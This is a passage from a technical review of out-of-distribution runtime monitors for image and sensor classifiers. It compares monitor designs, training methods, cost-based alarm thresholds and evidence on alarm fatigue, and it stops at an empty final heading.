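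The 7% figure depends on how many novel inputs are in the test. The CIFAR-10 network described earlier misclassifies 6.3% of known pictures. In a test with 10,000 known and 10,000 novel pictures, it makes 630 errors on the known pictures and 10,000 on the novel ones, and a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of these errors. If only ten inputs in 10,000 are novel, the network makes about 629 errors on known pictures and ten on novel ones, and the same detector catches less than 2%. A monitor that detects only novelty therefore misses most errors when novel inputs are rare.

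Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios, and the ranking depended on the target. Outside the Box, the box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, caught the largest share of classifier errors but not of OOD inputs. This part of the evidence is weaker because the box monitor has no adjustable threshold, while the other five used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall. Some of the difference may therefore come from the thresholds rather than the scores.

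Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, using 45 classifiers and eight test collections. Four collections contained new classes, and the other four contained known classes, including corrupted and artistic versions. When they scored monitors on rejecting wrong answers and accepting right ones, no newer method consistently beat the softmax rule by a significant margin.

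In one comparison, they measured the miss rates of the softmax rule and a newer method, GradNorm, on the same four collections of new classes, and the better method depended on the target. The softmax rule's miss rate was 27.5% worse than GradNorm's when all ImageNet validation pictures counted as known, but 16.6% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

This is probably because misread pictures tend to have low top shares. To accept 95% of all known pictures, the monitor needs a threshold loose enough to let many of the misread ones through, and novel pictures get through with them. The threshold can be stricter once misread pictures no longer count as known.

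The case for testing a monitor on the classifier's errors is strong. Users care whether the classifier is correct, and testers can check this on any labelled picture without deciding how much fog makes an input OOD.

Testing for unfamiliarity is still useful. Novel images remain novel after engineers retrain the classifier, as long as the list of classes stays the same, whereas the set of errors changes with each retraining. A correct answer on a very strange input may also be luck, which is no reason to trust the next answer. And the right fallback may depend on whether a sign is novel or just hard to read, because a second photograph helps only with signs that the classifier has learned.

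A single score for all errors can also hide missed novel inputs, the failure that matters most here. In the example of 629 misread pictures and ten novel ones, a monitor that caught every misread picture and missed every novel one would have a recall of 98%. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD inputs in tests for classifier errors, which they say researchers rarely do. But misses on novel inputs still need a separate count, with the threshold set on known pictures that the classifier gets right.

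## Which design changes lower the miss rate, and what do they cost in false alarms?

The simplest way to lower a monitor's miss rate is to make it accept fewer inputs. If the new version accepts nothing that the old one rejected, misses can't increase and false alarms can't decrease. Most adjustments to box and pattern monitors either shrink or enlarge the accepted region, so they trade one error for the other. Shrinking it can still be worthwhile if most of the newly rejected inputs are novel. Lowering both error rates usually takes better information, such as more training data, a retrained network or a second view of the input.

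### Adjusting the boxes

Clustering makes a box monitor stricter, because each cluster's box lies inside the single box that would otherwise surround the whole class. In the earlier two-neuron example, one of class A's four training inputs, at (0.52, 0.48), lies apart from the others. If that input has its own cluster, the main box ends at 0.40 on the first neuron instead of 0.52, and the monitor rejects a novel input at (0.46, 0.47) that it would have accepted before. It would also reject a known input at that point. Henzinger and colleagues consider clustering optional but found that it can improve precision substantially, which would mean that the added alarms were correct more often than the earlier ones.

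Monitoring several layers has a similar effect if the monitor accepts an input only when every layer's boxes contain it. Suppose each of two layers misses 40% of novel inputs and raises false alarms on 2% of known ones. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 16% of novel inputs and raises false alarms on about 4% of known ones. If both layers miss the same inputs, the miss rate stays at 40%.

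Henzinger and colleagues tried monitoring every combination of the last three hidden layers on handwritten digits. Monitoring more layers raised more alarms, and most of the extra alarms were correct. The last layer alone was precise enough when the network knew many classes, but no single layer matched the combination when it knew only a few. The same three researchers and a fourth later wrote that a single layer is typically the best choice (Kueffner, Lukina and colleagues, 2023, *Into the unknown*). A team would therefore have to test on its own network whether combining layers helps.

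Designers can also scale the boxes directly. For each test input outside the boxes, Henzinger and colleagues calculated how much the boxes would have to grow to contain it, which gave them both error rates for every box size. On digits with five known and five novel classes, enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 was just enough to remove all false alarms. This would widen class A's range on the first neuron from 0.30–0.52 to about 0.29–0.53. Any further enlargement could only have added misses. But they found the factor using the test pictures, so new pictures of the known digits might still cause a few false alarms.

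Other shapes did not help much. A ball has the same radius in every direction, so it is too coarse for neurons with different ranges. An "octagon", a box with extra diagonal limits for each pair of neurons, is tighter, so it can catch more novel inputs but also raises more false alarms. Boxes in four layers missed fewer novel inputs and raised fewer false alarms than octagons in one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. Some of that advantage probably comes from the three extra layers.

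#### Leaving out misclassified training pictures

A box must contain its most extreme point, so a few unusual pictures can make it much larger. Guérin and colleagues' network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. In a two-dimensional projection of the pictures' features, the misclassified ones were often far from the rest of their class and made the boxes much larger.

They then built a box monitor without clustering, once from all the training pictures and once from only the correctly classified ones. Across their 54 scenarios, leaving out the misclassified pictures lowered the mean share of the classifier's errors that the monitor missed from 25% to 23%. Mean precision was 0.68 both times.

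Removing points helps the monitor catch more errors but also adds a few false alarms, so Guérin and colleagues are slightly too generous in concluding that it discards no additional valid predictions. Removing points can only shrink a box, so all the earlier false alarms remain. At a precision of 0.68, 75 correct alarms come with about 35 false ones, and 77 come with about 36. The researchers' statistical test also found a small but significant loss of precision (p = 0.0016), which rounding hides. The gain in recall was much clearer (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹), and the change is easy to make, so it is worthwhile despite the extra false alarms.

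### Using fewer false alarms to pay for a stricter setting

Pattern monitors can raise far too many false alarms, as the stop-sign results showed. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes the same problem on a laboratory race track, where a network picked waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. Tiny changes in daylight could set off the monitor when nothing unusual had happened. Cheng considers even a 1% false-alarm rate unacceptable for automated driving.

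The proposed monitor allows for such changes when it stores the training patterns:

1. For each training image, take the pixels or the values at an early layer, and let each value vary by up to Δ in either direction.
2. For each monitored neuron, calculate a lower and an upper limit on the values that this variation could produce.
3. If both limits are above the neuron's cut-off, store "on". If both are below, store "off". If the cut-off lies between them, store both possibilities.

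For example, if the first of four neurons is always on, the last is always off and the middle two could be either, the monitor stores 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. The same method works for boxes, which must then contain each neuron's whole range.

Cheng proves that an input never sets off an alarm if its values at the chosen layer are all within Δ of those of some training image. This rules out certain false alarms, but the method can only enlarge the region the monitor accepts, so it could increase misses.

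On the track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, that would be a drop from about eleven a minute to about two. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as well as before. Cheng does not give the detection rates, so a moderate loss in detection is possible. These scenes were also departures from the operating conditions, not novel classes for a classifier. Cheng warns that some monitors with no false alarms rarely raised any alarm.

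A team that can tolerate 0.62% false alarms would now have a margin of about half a percentage point. It could use that margin for a stricter setting, such as a smaller Δ or a second monitored layer. It could also use an option that Cheng describes and record which of four ranges each neuron's value falls in, instead of only whether the neuron is on or off.

Reducing the spread of familiarity scores for known inputs can reduce misses. In the earlier example, Monitor A's scores for known inputs had a standard deviation of 1, and it missed 43% of OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a design change lowered that standard deviation to 0.8 and changed nothing else, false alarms would fall to 2% at the old threshold of 0.355, while misses would stay at 43%. Raising the threshold to 0.684 would then bring false alarms back to 5% and cut misses to 37%.

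### Combining Gaussian and box monitors

Extreme training values stretch a box, but they have less influence on a Gaussian monitor, which fits a normal distribution to each neuron's values for each class. The monitor then gives each neuron a range that contains about 95% of its training values. Few pictures have every value in range. With 40 independent neurons, only 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, of known pictures would. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only when too few values are in range. However, it cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

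Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, addressed this by clustering the training values first, as the box monitor does, and fitting the ranges to each cluster. They set every threshold so that 90% of correctly classified known pictures would pass. The miss rates below follow from the recall they report:

| Classifier | Inputs to reject | Gaussian monitor | Gaussian monitor with three clusters |
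|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 81% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 pictures | 92% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Misread known pictures | 89% | 78% |
| German traffic signs | CIFAR-10 pictures | 30% | 25% |
| German traffic signs | Misread known signs | 59% | 50% |

The combination improves on the Gaussian monitor because it misses fewer novel pictures at the same false-alarm rate. But the Gaussian monitor did poorly on CIFAR-10, where rejecting pictures at random would have missed 90% of the novel ones. The CIFAR-10 recall figures for novel pictures are all whole percentages, which suggests samples of only about 100 pictures, so small differences mean little.

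The older Mahalanobis monitor, without clusters, did better than the combination on some of the same tests, missing 43% of the traffic signs and 75% of the CIFAR-100 pictures. Clustering helped another monitor, but when Hashemi and colleagues gave this one three clusters, its miss rates rose to 57% and 79%. This may be because its formula already accounts for how neurons vary together, and clustering leaves fewer pictures in each cluster from which to estimate that variation.

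### Retraining on misses found by search

Phan and colleagues searched directly for misses, which in their case are dangerous machine states that the network classifies as safe. A simulator or a verification program can determine whether a given state is dangerous. A search program looks for states where the network's prediction is furthest from the truth, and the researchers retrain the network on the misses it finds. They repeat the search and retraining until the search finds no more misses.

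For models of a neuron, a quadcopter and a helicopter, five to ten rounds eliminated the misses in a test of 10,000 states and raised false alarms only slightly. For a model of a car's powertrain, the search still found about 70 misses in each round, and the researchers stopped after 150 rounds. They also tried a much simpler method, lowering the network's threshold for predicting danger from 0.5 to 0.34.

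| Powertrain classifier | Misses per 10,000 states | False alarms per 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Before either change | 33 | 48 |
| After 150 rounds of retraining | 15 | 289 |
| With the lower threshold | 21 | about 70 |

The last figure is calculated from the reported 0.1-percentage-point loss of accuracy. Retraining added about 13 false alarms for each miss it removed, and the lower threshold added about two. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the threshold, since the last few misses usually add the most false alarms to remove. Still, the lower threshold seems worth trying first.

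More training data worked better than either. Increasing the training set from 20,000 to a million states cut the powertrain classifier's misses from 1.28% to 0.33% of all test states and raised its accuracy from 96.68% to 99.25%. False alarms must therefore also have fallen, from about 2.0% to 0.4% of all test states.

The search method is hard to apply to novel inputs because it needs a defined space to search and a source of true answers. Engineers could use it to find simulated fog conditions in which a monitor accepts the classifier's misreading of a stop sign, but they can't use it to search for objects that nobody has thought of.

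### Training with sample outliers

Another way to change the network is outlier exposure, which shows it unfamiliar pictures during training and teaches it to be unsure about them. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a loss with two parts. Written out with cross-entropy, the usual measure of how far the network's shares are from a target, it is

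loss = cross-entropy(known picture, true class) + β × cross-entropy(outlier, equal shares)

For a classifier with 43 traffic signs, the training target for an outlier is a share of 1/43 for each sign. The weight β sets how much this target counts relative to classifying known signs correctly. If training succeeds, the highest share for a novel sign is low, so even the simple softmax rule can catch it.

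*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classifiers, also tests a network with an extra class for unknown inputs. It treats this network as a kind of upper bound on what training can achieve when developers know in advance what the novel inputs will be, which they rarely do.

Training with outliers can reduce both misses and false alarms, as it did in the maritime study by Becktor and colleagues, but the benefit depends on which outliers are used. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with photographs as outliers and found no improvement on handwritten digits, probably because digits look very different from photographs. *BootOOD* (2025) points out that even carefully chosen outliers may not capture the fine distinctions between known classes and novel ones that resemble them.

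The drawbacks may not show up in an ordinary test. Li and colleagues found extra errors on known classes with a changed appearance, and the monitor has to catch these too. The network may also become unsure about foggy signs that it still reads correctly, and the monitor would then reject them. A false-alarm rate measured on clear pictures would not include these false alarms.

*AOE* (2026) argues that training the network to give outliers equal probabilities across the known classes, as outlier exposure does, limits how well it can separate known from unknown inputs. Its alternative lets an outlier keep some resemblance to particular known classes, but the advantage shrinks when the outliers resemble none of them. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) improves a method that averages network weights during training. On CIFAR-100 with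 outlier exposure, its correction raised accuracy from 69.9% to 72.7% and reduced the energy score's FPR95 on house numbers from 75% to 60%.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as outliers. Standard outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 69%, and a newer variant reduced it to 64% while raising accuracy from 77.3% to 78.9%. But AUROC fell from 85.8% to 80.8%, so the variant was better at the threshold used for FPR95 but worse on average across all thresholds.

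As with tuning, a fair test of outlier exposure needs separate outliers for training and evaluation. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) states that the original method allows some overlap between the two, and its own benchmark takes them from different groups of data.

### Asking people to label alarms

Active monitoring uses real novel inputs instead of samples chosen in advance. In the system of Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), *Into the Unknown*, a person labels each input that the monitor rejects, and the monitor and a copy of the network learn from the labels. The monitor replaces the yes-or-no test of the box with a distance:

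d(p) = max over i of |cᵢ − pᵢ| / rᵢ

Here p is the list of values in the hidden layer (usually after a transformation that reduces its length), c is the centre of a cluster and rᵢ is the radius of its box in direction i. The monitor uses the nearest cluster of the predicted class and initially raises an alarm when the distance exceeds 1. What happens next depends on the label:

- **The classifier was right.** If fewer than 90% of recent alarms were correct, the monitor moves its cluster centres and raises the threshold for that class.
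- **The class is novel.** Once the labelled examples reach about 5% of the average size of a known class, the network learns the new class.
- **The classifier misread a known class.** The network retrains if its accuracy has fallen below 95% of the original level.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Teaching the network a new class avoids this trade-off for that class, because its members are no longer novel and the network can classify them correctly.

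Each experiment started with about half the classes in a collection and limited the number of labels. For German traffic signs, the network began with 22 of 43 classes, and a person could label up to 1,960 pictures. With the distance monitor, the network ended with 37 known classes, and 67% of alarms were correct. With a softmax threshold, it ended with 34 classes, and 75% of alarms were correct. With random alarms, it ended with 25 classes, and 29% of alarms were correct. On CIFAR-10, the distance monitor had the highest share of correct alarms, 75% against 53% for softmax. These figures don't show what share of novel inputs each monitor missed.

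Learning new classes can also increase classification errors. The adapted traffic-sign network was 87% accurate, compared with 88% for a network trained on all the classes from the start. On CIFAR-10, the adapted network was only 54% accurate, compared with 79%. Lukina and colleagues therefore describe the adapted network as an assistant for monitoring, not a replacement for the original classifier.

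More fundamentally, people label only the alarms, so if the monitor always mistakes sign 277.1 for the general overtaking ban, nobody will label it and the system will never learn it. Random checks of accepted inputs, like those in the hospital example, would help. The experiments also assumed that someone could answer immediately and that novel inputs were common, about half of the stream at first. In a car, alarms would have to be stored for later labelling, and collecting enough examples of a rare sign might take a long time.

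#### Making the network easier to monitor

Kueffner and colleagues extended this system by retraining the network to pack each class more tightly in the hidden layer. They added the distance d to the usual training loss and adjusted its weight to protect accuracy. With a minimum accuracy of 90%, for example, the distance gets 90% of the weight at 100% accuracy, 68% at 95%, and none at 90% or below.

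Tighter clusters leave more room for novel inputs to fall outside them. In almost all the experiments, the monitor became more accurate, mainly because it caught more novel inputs, and the network's own accuracy stayed about the same. False alarms fell on handwritten digits. On other collections they sometimes rose, but by less than the gain in recall, except in one test on clothing. In active monitoring of traffic signs, the method let the system learn 42 classes instead of 37 at the same precision. However, the team has to retrain the network, which gives up one of the main attractions of adding a monitor afterwards.

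### Adding time and meaning

Two monitors from 2026 use information beyond one network's response to one picture. Both look for objects that a detector missed, such as a pedestrian. Their results therefore show how additional information can help a monitor, but they don't measure how often monitors miss novel classes.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, studied a monitor for a detector that works with laser scans of traffic. The monitor reduces each hidden-layer channel to five numbers (the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles) and tracks them over four scans, which cover 1.5 seconds. The idea is that a failure often develops gradually, as when a parked van hides more and more of a cyclist. For comparison, an otherwise identical monitor used only the latest scan.

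| Measure | One scan | Four scans |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.686 | 0.704 |
| False alarms at 80% recall | 53.5% | 50.2% |
| False alarms at 95% recall | 81.8% | 75.9% |
| Recall at a fixed threshold of 0.5 | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| False alarms at a fixed threshold of 0.5 | 47.3% | 37.0% |

At the fixed threshold, the monitor with four scans has lower recall but raises fewer false alarms. At equal recall, it still raises slightly fewer. Even this monitor is far from practical use as a standalone alarm. The detector missed an object in about 15% of the test scans, so at 95% recall the monitor would raise an alarm on 79% of all scans, and only about 18% of the alarms would be correct. At 99% recall, every version raised false alarms on more than 90% of the scans without a missed object.

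The choice of layers mattered about as much as the number of scans. Two early layers worked best, and adding a third, later layer lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692. With all three layers, using four scans instead of one did not reduce false alarms at 95% recall.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compared a detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Two small networks convert the two sets of features into lists of 64 numbers, and the monitor measures the angle between the lists. Training on pictures with known detector failures makes the angle small when the detector has found everyone and large when it has missed someone. If the detector misses a person whom DINO's features still reflect, the two lists should differ.

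On ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of all people. With the monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the pictures the monitor accepted. With a nearest-neighbour monitor at the same setting, it found only 65.1%. Part of the difference between the monitors may come from the training labels, since the nearest-neighbour monitor was not trained on examples of failure. The share of people found can also rise if the monitor rejects crowded pictures, where the detector misses many people at once, so it does not measure the monitor's own miss rate.

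The new monitor's advantage over nearest neighbours nearly disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in pictures accepted by the new monitor and 32.8% in those accepted by nearest neighbours, across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. On sketches, nearest neighbours did better, with 32.7% against 29.5%. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the threshold they had chosen on ordinary photographs, so the false-alarm rates on these pictures may have differed from 5%.

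## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

Even with the best available score, engineers have to decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid one more miss. If they know how much harm each type of error does and how common novel inputs are, they can calculate the threshold that minimizes expected harm.

### The cost rule

Suppose a share p of all inputs is novel, a false alarm costs C_alarm, and a miss costs C_miss more than a correct alarm, which has its own cost because it triggers the fallback. For a familiarity score s, the probability densities f_novel(s) and f_known(s) describe how often novel and known inputs get a score close to s.

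Accepting inputs with this score has an expected cost proportional to p·f_novel(s)·C_miss, because only the novel ones do harm. Rejecting them has an expected cost proportional to (1 − p)·f_known(s)·C_alarm. Rejection is cheaper when the first product is larger than the second, which gives the rule for raising an alarm:

f_novel(s) / f_known(s) > (1 − p)·C_alarm / (p·C_miss)

The left side, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more often novel inputs get this score than known ones do. The right side is the same for every input, so engineers can calculate it once.

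Equivalently, the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability that the input is novel exceeds C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss). If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, this threshold is 1 in 1,001. The same formula applies to the machine-state classifier of Phan and colleagues, who lowered its threshold for predicting danger from 0.5 to 0.34. If the classifier's outputs are accurate probabilities, 0.34 is the best threshold when a miss costs about twice as much as a false alarm.

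Chow published a rule for rejecting doubtful inputs in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two classes, where the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection. The classifier answers only if one class has a probability above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it rejects every input whose more likely class has a probability of 80% or less. Chow's rule handles ambiguous inputs from known classes and assumes that no inputs are novel.

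Later work combines the two reasons for rejection. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, proved that the cheapest policy is to reject an input x when

r(x) + C_miss · p/(1 − p) · g(x) > C_alarm

Here r(x) is the expected cost of the classifier's errors if the input is known, and g(x) is the likelihood ratio of OOD to known inputs. The rule reduces to the cost rule above when r(x) is zero and to Chow's rule when p is zero.

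For example, suppose a false alarm costs 1, any wrong answer costs 1,000, and one input in 1,000 is novel. If the classifier would misread a sign with probability 0.0006, that sign has r(x) = 0.6. If its likelihood ratio is also 0.6, the total is about 1.2, so the monitor should reject the sign, although neither value would be enough by itself.

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023), Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues derived an equivalent rule and used it to show that a fixed threshold on the largest softmax share can fail badly. If an input fits each of ten known classes equally well, its largest share is 10% whether the probability that it belongs to a novel class is 1% or 99%, so the threshold gives the same decision in both cases.

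### A worked example

Suppose familiarity scores follow a normal distribution with mean 3 for known inputs and mean 0 for novel ones, both with standard deviation 1. The likelihood ratio is then exp(4.5 − 3s). With one novel input in 1,000, the monitor should raise an alarm when

s < 1.5 − ⅓ ln(999 · C_alarm / C_miss)

These are the expected results for a million inputs, of which 1,000 are novel:

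| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 23.2% | 1.2% | 232 | 11,700 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 67 | 66,800 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23.2% | 12 | 231,800 | 0.4% |

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the two error rates are equal because the higher cost of a miss almost exactly offsets the rarity of novel inputs. Moving from this setting to the strictest one prevents 55 misses and adds 165,000 false alarms, or about 3,000 for each miss prevented. That is worthwhile at a cost ratio of 10,000 but not at 1,000.

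Most alarms are false in every row, even though each threshold gives the lowest total cost for that row's miss and false-alarm costs. A low share of correct alarms therefore does not prove that the threshold is badly set. When a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, raising an alarm is worthwhile even for an input that is almost certainly known.

### Rare events and unreliable alarms

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes the same calculation for programs that monitor computer systems for break-ins. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real events, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging how likely an alarm is to be correct.

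The computer installation in the article produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records show evidence of an attack.

| Share of attack records detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Detecting 30% fewer attack records barely changes the share of alarms that are correct, but a hundredfold increase in the false-alarm rate makes nearly all alarms false. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

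In the worked example, a threshold of about −0.39 would make half of the alarms correct, but the monitor would then miss 65% of novel inputs. No threshold on this score gives both few misses and mostly correct alarms. Getting both would require a score that separates novel inputs from the rest much better.

Axelsson's conclusion depends on what happens after an alarm. If the fallback is automatic, safe and uses few resources, 66,800 false alarms may be tolerable. Axelsson, however, was writing about a single security officer with other duties, and believed that if most alarms were false, that person would soon learn to ignore them all. No experiments had tested this in computer security at the time, so Axelsson relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Realistic tests are still scarce in the field. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation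 in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey covering 87 core studies, finds that algorithms have advanced faster than evidence about how they perform in operation.

### When false alarms cause misses

When people respond to the alarms, a false alarm can slow their response to the next real one. The cost rule omits this effect because it treats each false alarm as a separate, fixed cost. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) attributes the many false alarms in safety-related workplaces to designers who set thresholds very low to avoid misses. People then lose trust in the alarms and respond more slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

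For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 40 sessions with 36 nurses in a children's hospital. They counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By this standard, 87% of the alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward were non-actionable. They then measured how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms, and compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

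| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The figures fit alarm fatigue but don't prove it. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, and a nurse whose patient needed a lot of care may have had less time to respond. The top group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms. On the ward, the observed median response time was lowest in the top group, at 8.3 minutes, and the slowdown came from the alarms that went unanswered longest. A quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in the bottom group.

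Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue: overload, when people have too much to deal with, and desensitisation, when they get used to an alert they have seen many times. This matters to designers because extra staff would relieve overload but might do little about desensitisation.

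Bonafide and colleagues found that 76% of alarms in intensive care correctly described the patient's state, but only 13% called for action. A novelty monitor could likewise raise correct alarms about harmless objects, such as an unfamiliar kind of street lamp, and its false-alarm rate would not include them.

Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched alarms off. The evidence for drivers is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports an experiment with road scenes in which participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied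 with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates.

A simple formula shows how little fatigue it takes to cancel the benefit of a stricter threshold. If the monitor's miss rate is m and people act on a share h of its alarms, then

effective miss rate = 1 − h(1 − m)

In the worked example, the stricter setting lowers the miss rate m from 6.7% to 1.2%. If people acted on every alarm at the first setting but ignored 6% of alarms at the second, the effective miss rate would be slightly higher at the second. That seems quite possible, because the second setting produces more than three times as many false alarms. An automatic fallback doesn't depend on people's attention, but the people responsible for it may delay it or switch it off, as Uber did when it held back emergency braking for one second.

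### Frames and events

Error rates per frame can be misleading for a video camera. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means a false alarm about every three seconds, or 1,080 an hour. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would mean allowing only one in every 108,000 frames. With the score distributions of the worked example, a threshold that strict would miss 90% of the frames that show a novel object.

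The miss rate per frame can mislead in the other direction, because the monitor has several chances to detect the same object. Suppose unfamiliar animals are each in view for 30 frames, and the monitor flags half of all these frames. If its errors were independent between frames, it would almost certainly flag any given animal, on average by the second frame. If instead it flags some animals in every frame and others in none, it misses half of the animals.

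Engineers can use the extra frames to reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. With independent frames and a 1% false-alarm rate, three false alarms in a row would occur about once every nine hours. But this delays detection. For the animal that sets off the monitor on half the frames, the average wait for three alarms in a row is 14 frames instead of two, an extra 0.4 seconds. There is also a 9% chance that the 30 frames include no three alarms in a row.

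In practice, false alarms tend to last for several frames, since an odd shadow looks much the same a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose the false-alarm rate is still 1%, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing in the next frame. The alarms then come in bursts about every 33 seconds. Requiring three alarm frames in a row removes only 19% of the bursts, so one still gets through about every 41 seconds. Removing 99% of them would require 45 in a row, which takes about 1.5 seconds. At 75 mph, a car travels about 50 metres in that time.

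How much a waiting period reduces false alarms depends on how long they last. In a newborn unit in Kenya, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) recorded 565,413 alarms, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second waiting period would have suppressed these and left about 73,500. But it would have delayed every remaining alarm by 30 seconds, and some of the suppressed alarms may have been real.

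Adding up evidence over time is more flexible than counting alarms in a row. Mittag and colleagues include the cumulative-sum method, which dates from 1954, in their benchmark:

g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − v − k)

Here e_t is the novelty score at time t, v is its usual average, and k is an allowance for normal variation. The monitor raises an alarm when the running total g_t reaches a limit. Suppose v is 0.2, k is 0.1 and the limit is 1. A single frame with a score of 0.9 adds only 0.6, and the total shrinks as the scores return to normal. An object that scores 0.5 in every frame adds 0.2 each time and sets off an alarm after five frames. The method can therefore catch objects that never look very strange, but it is less suited to brief events.

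The costs in the cost rule also apply to whole events rather than single frames. Missing an animal in one frame does no harm if the monitor catches it in the next and there is still time to brake. For a car, p should therefore be the share of encounters that involve something novel, and a miss should mean that no alarm came in time. Useful measures for such a system are false alarms per hour and the share of novel objects it catches before a deadline.

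### What if the numbers are wrong?

Engineers rarely know p before release, and a rate measured in one city may be wrong for another. The costs are also hard to state, partly because they are often in different units, as Franc and colleagues observe. For example, a hospital would have to express a delayed cancer diagnosis in hours of a specialist's time.

Moderate errors in these numbers are not disastrous. The rule depends only on the cost ratio multiplied by the odds p/(1 − p), so for rare novel inputs a tenfold error in p has nearly the same effect as a tenfold error in the cost ratio. In the worked example, either error moves the threshold by 0.77. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, and novel inputs are ten times rarer or more common than the engineers assumed, the total cost is about double that of the right threshold.

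Misjudging the distribution of novel scores is a bigger problem. Suppose novel inputs resemble known ones more than expected, so their mean score is 1.5 rather than 0. At a threshold of 1.5, the monitor then misses half of them instead of 6.7%. The false-alarm rate stays the same, so tests on known inputs don't reveal the extra misses.

A single threshold is the best policy only if lower familiarity always makes novelty more likely. Monitor A, from the section on measurement, gives OOD inputs more variable scores than known inputs, so very high scores also suggest novelty. If the right side of the cost rule is 1, the monitor should raise an alarm for scores below 0.76 or above 4.57. If one input in 1,000 is OOD and a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should reject every input, and no threshold would make the classifier worth using.

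Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that, without further assumptions, no method can reliably learn a nearly optimal rule from known inputs alone, however many are collected. Their method also uses an unlabelled mixture of known and OOD inputs. Recordings from a system in use could provide this mixture, but if only one input in 1,000 is novel, 100,000 recordings would contain about 100 novel inputs, and these may not resemble the novel inputs that arrive the following year.

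Instead of setting costs, users can set limits on the two error rates. In a method by Franc, Prusa and Paplham, the user specifies the minimum share of known inputs to accept and the maximum miss rate. The best monitor is the one that lets through the fewest errors on known inputs within those limits. In a test on artificial data, they required at least 70% acceptance and at most 20% misses. A score for novelty alone left an error rate of 15.7% on accepted known inputs, and a combined score lowered it to 13.3%. A score for classifier errors alone could not meet the limits. This approach needs neither p nor the costs, but checking the miss rate still requires OOD examples. Vishwakarma and colleagues obtain these during operation from experts' labels, and their method for adjusting the threshold has a statistical guarantee under certain conditions.

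### Accepting 95% of known inputs

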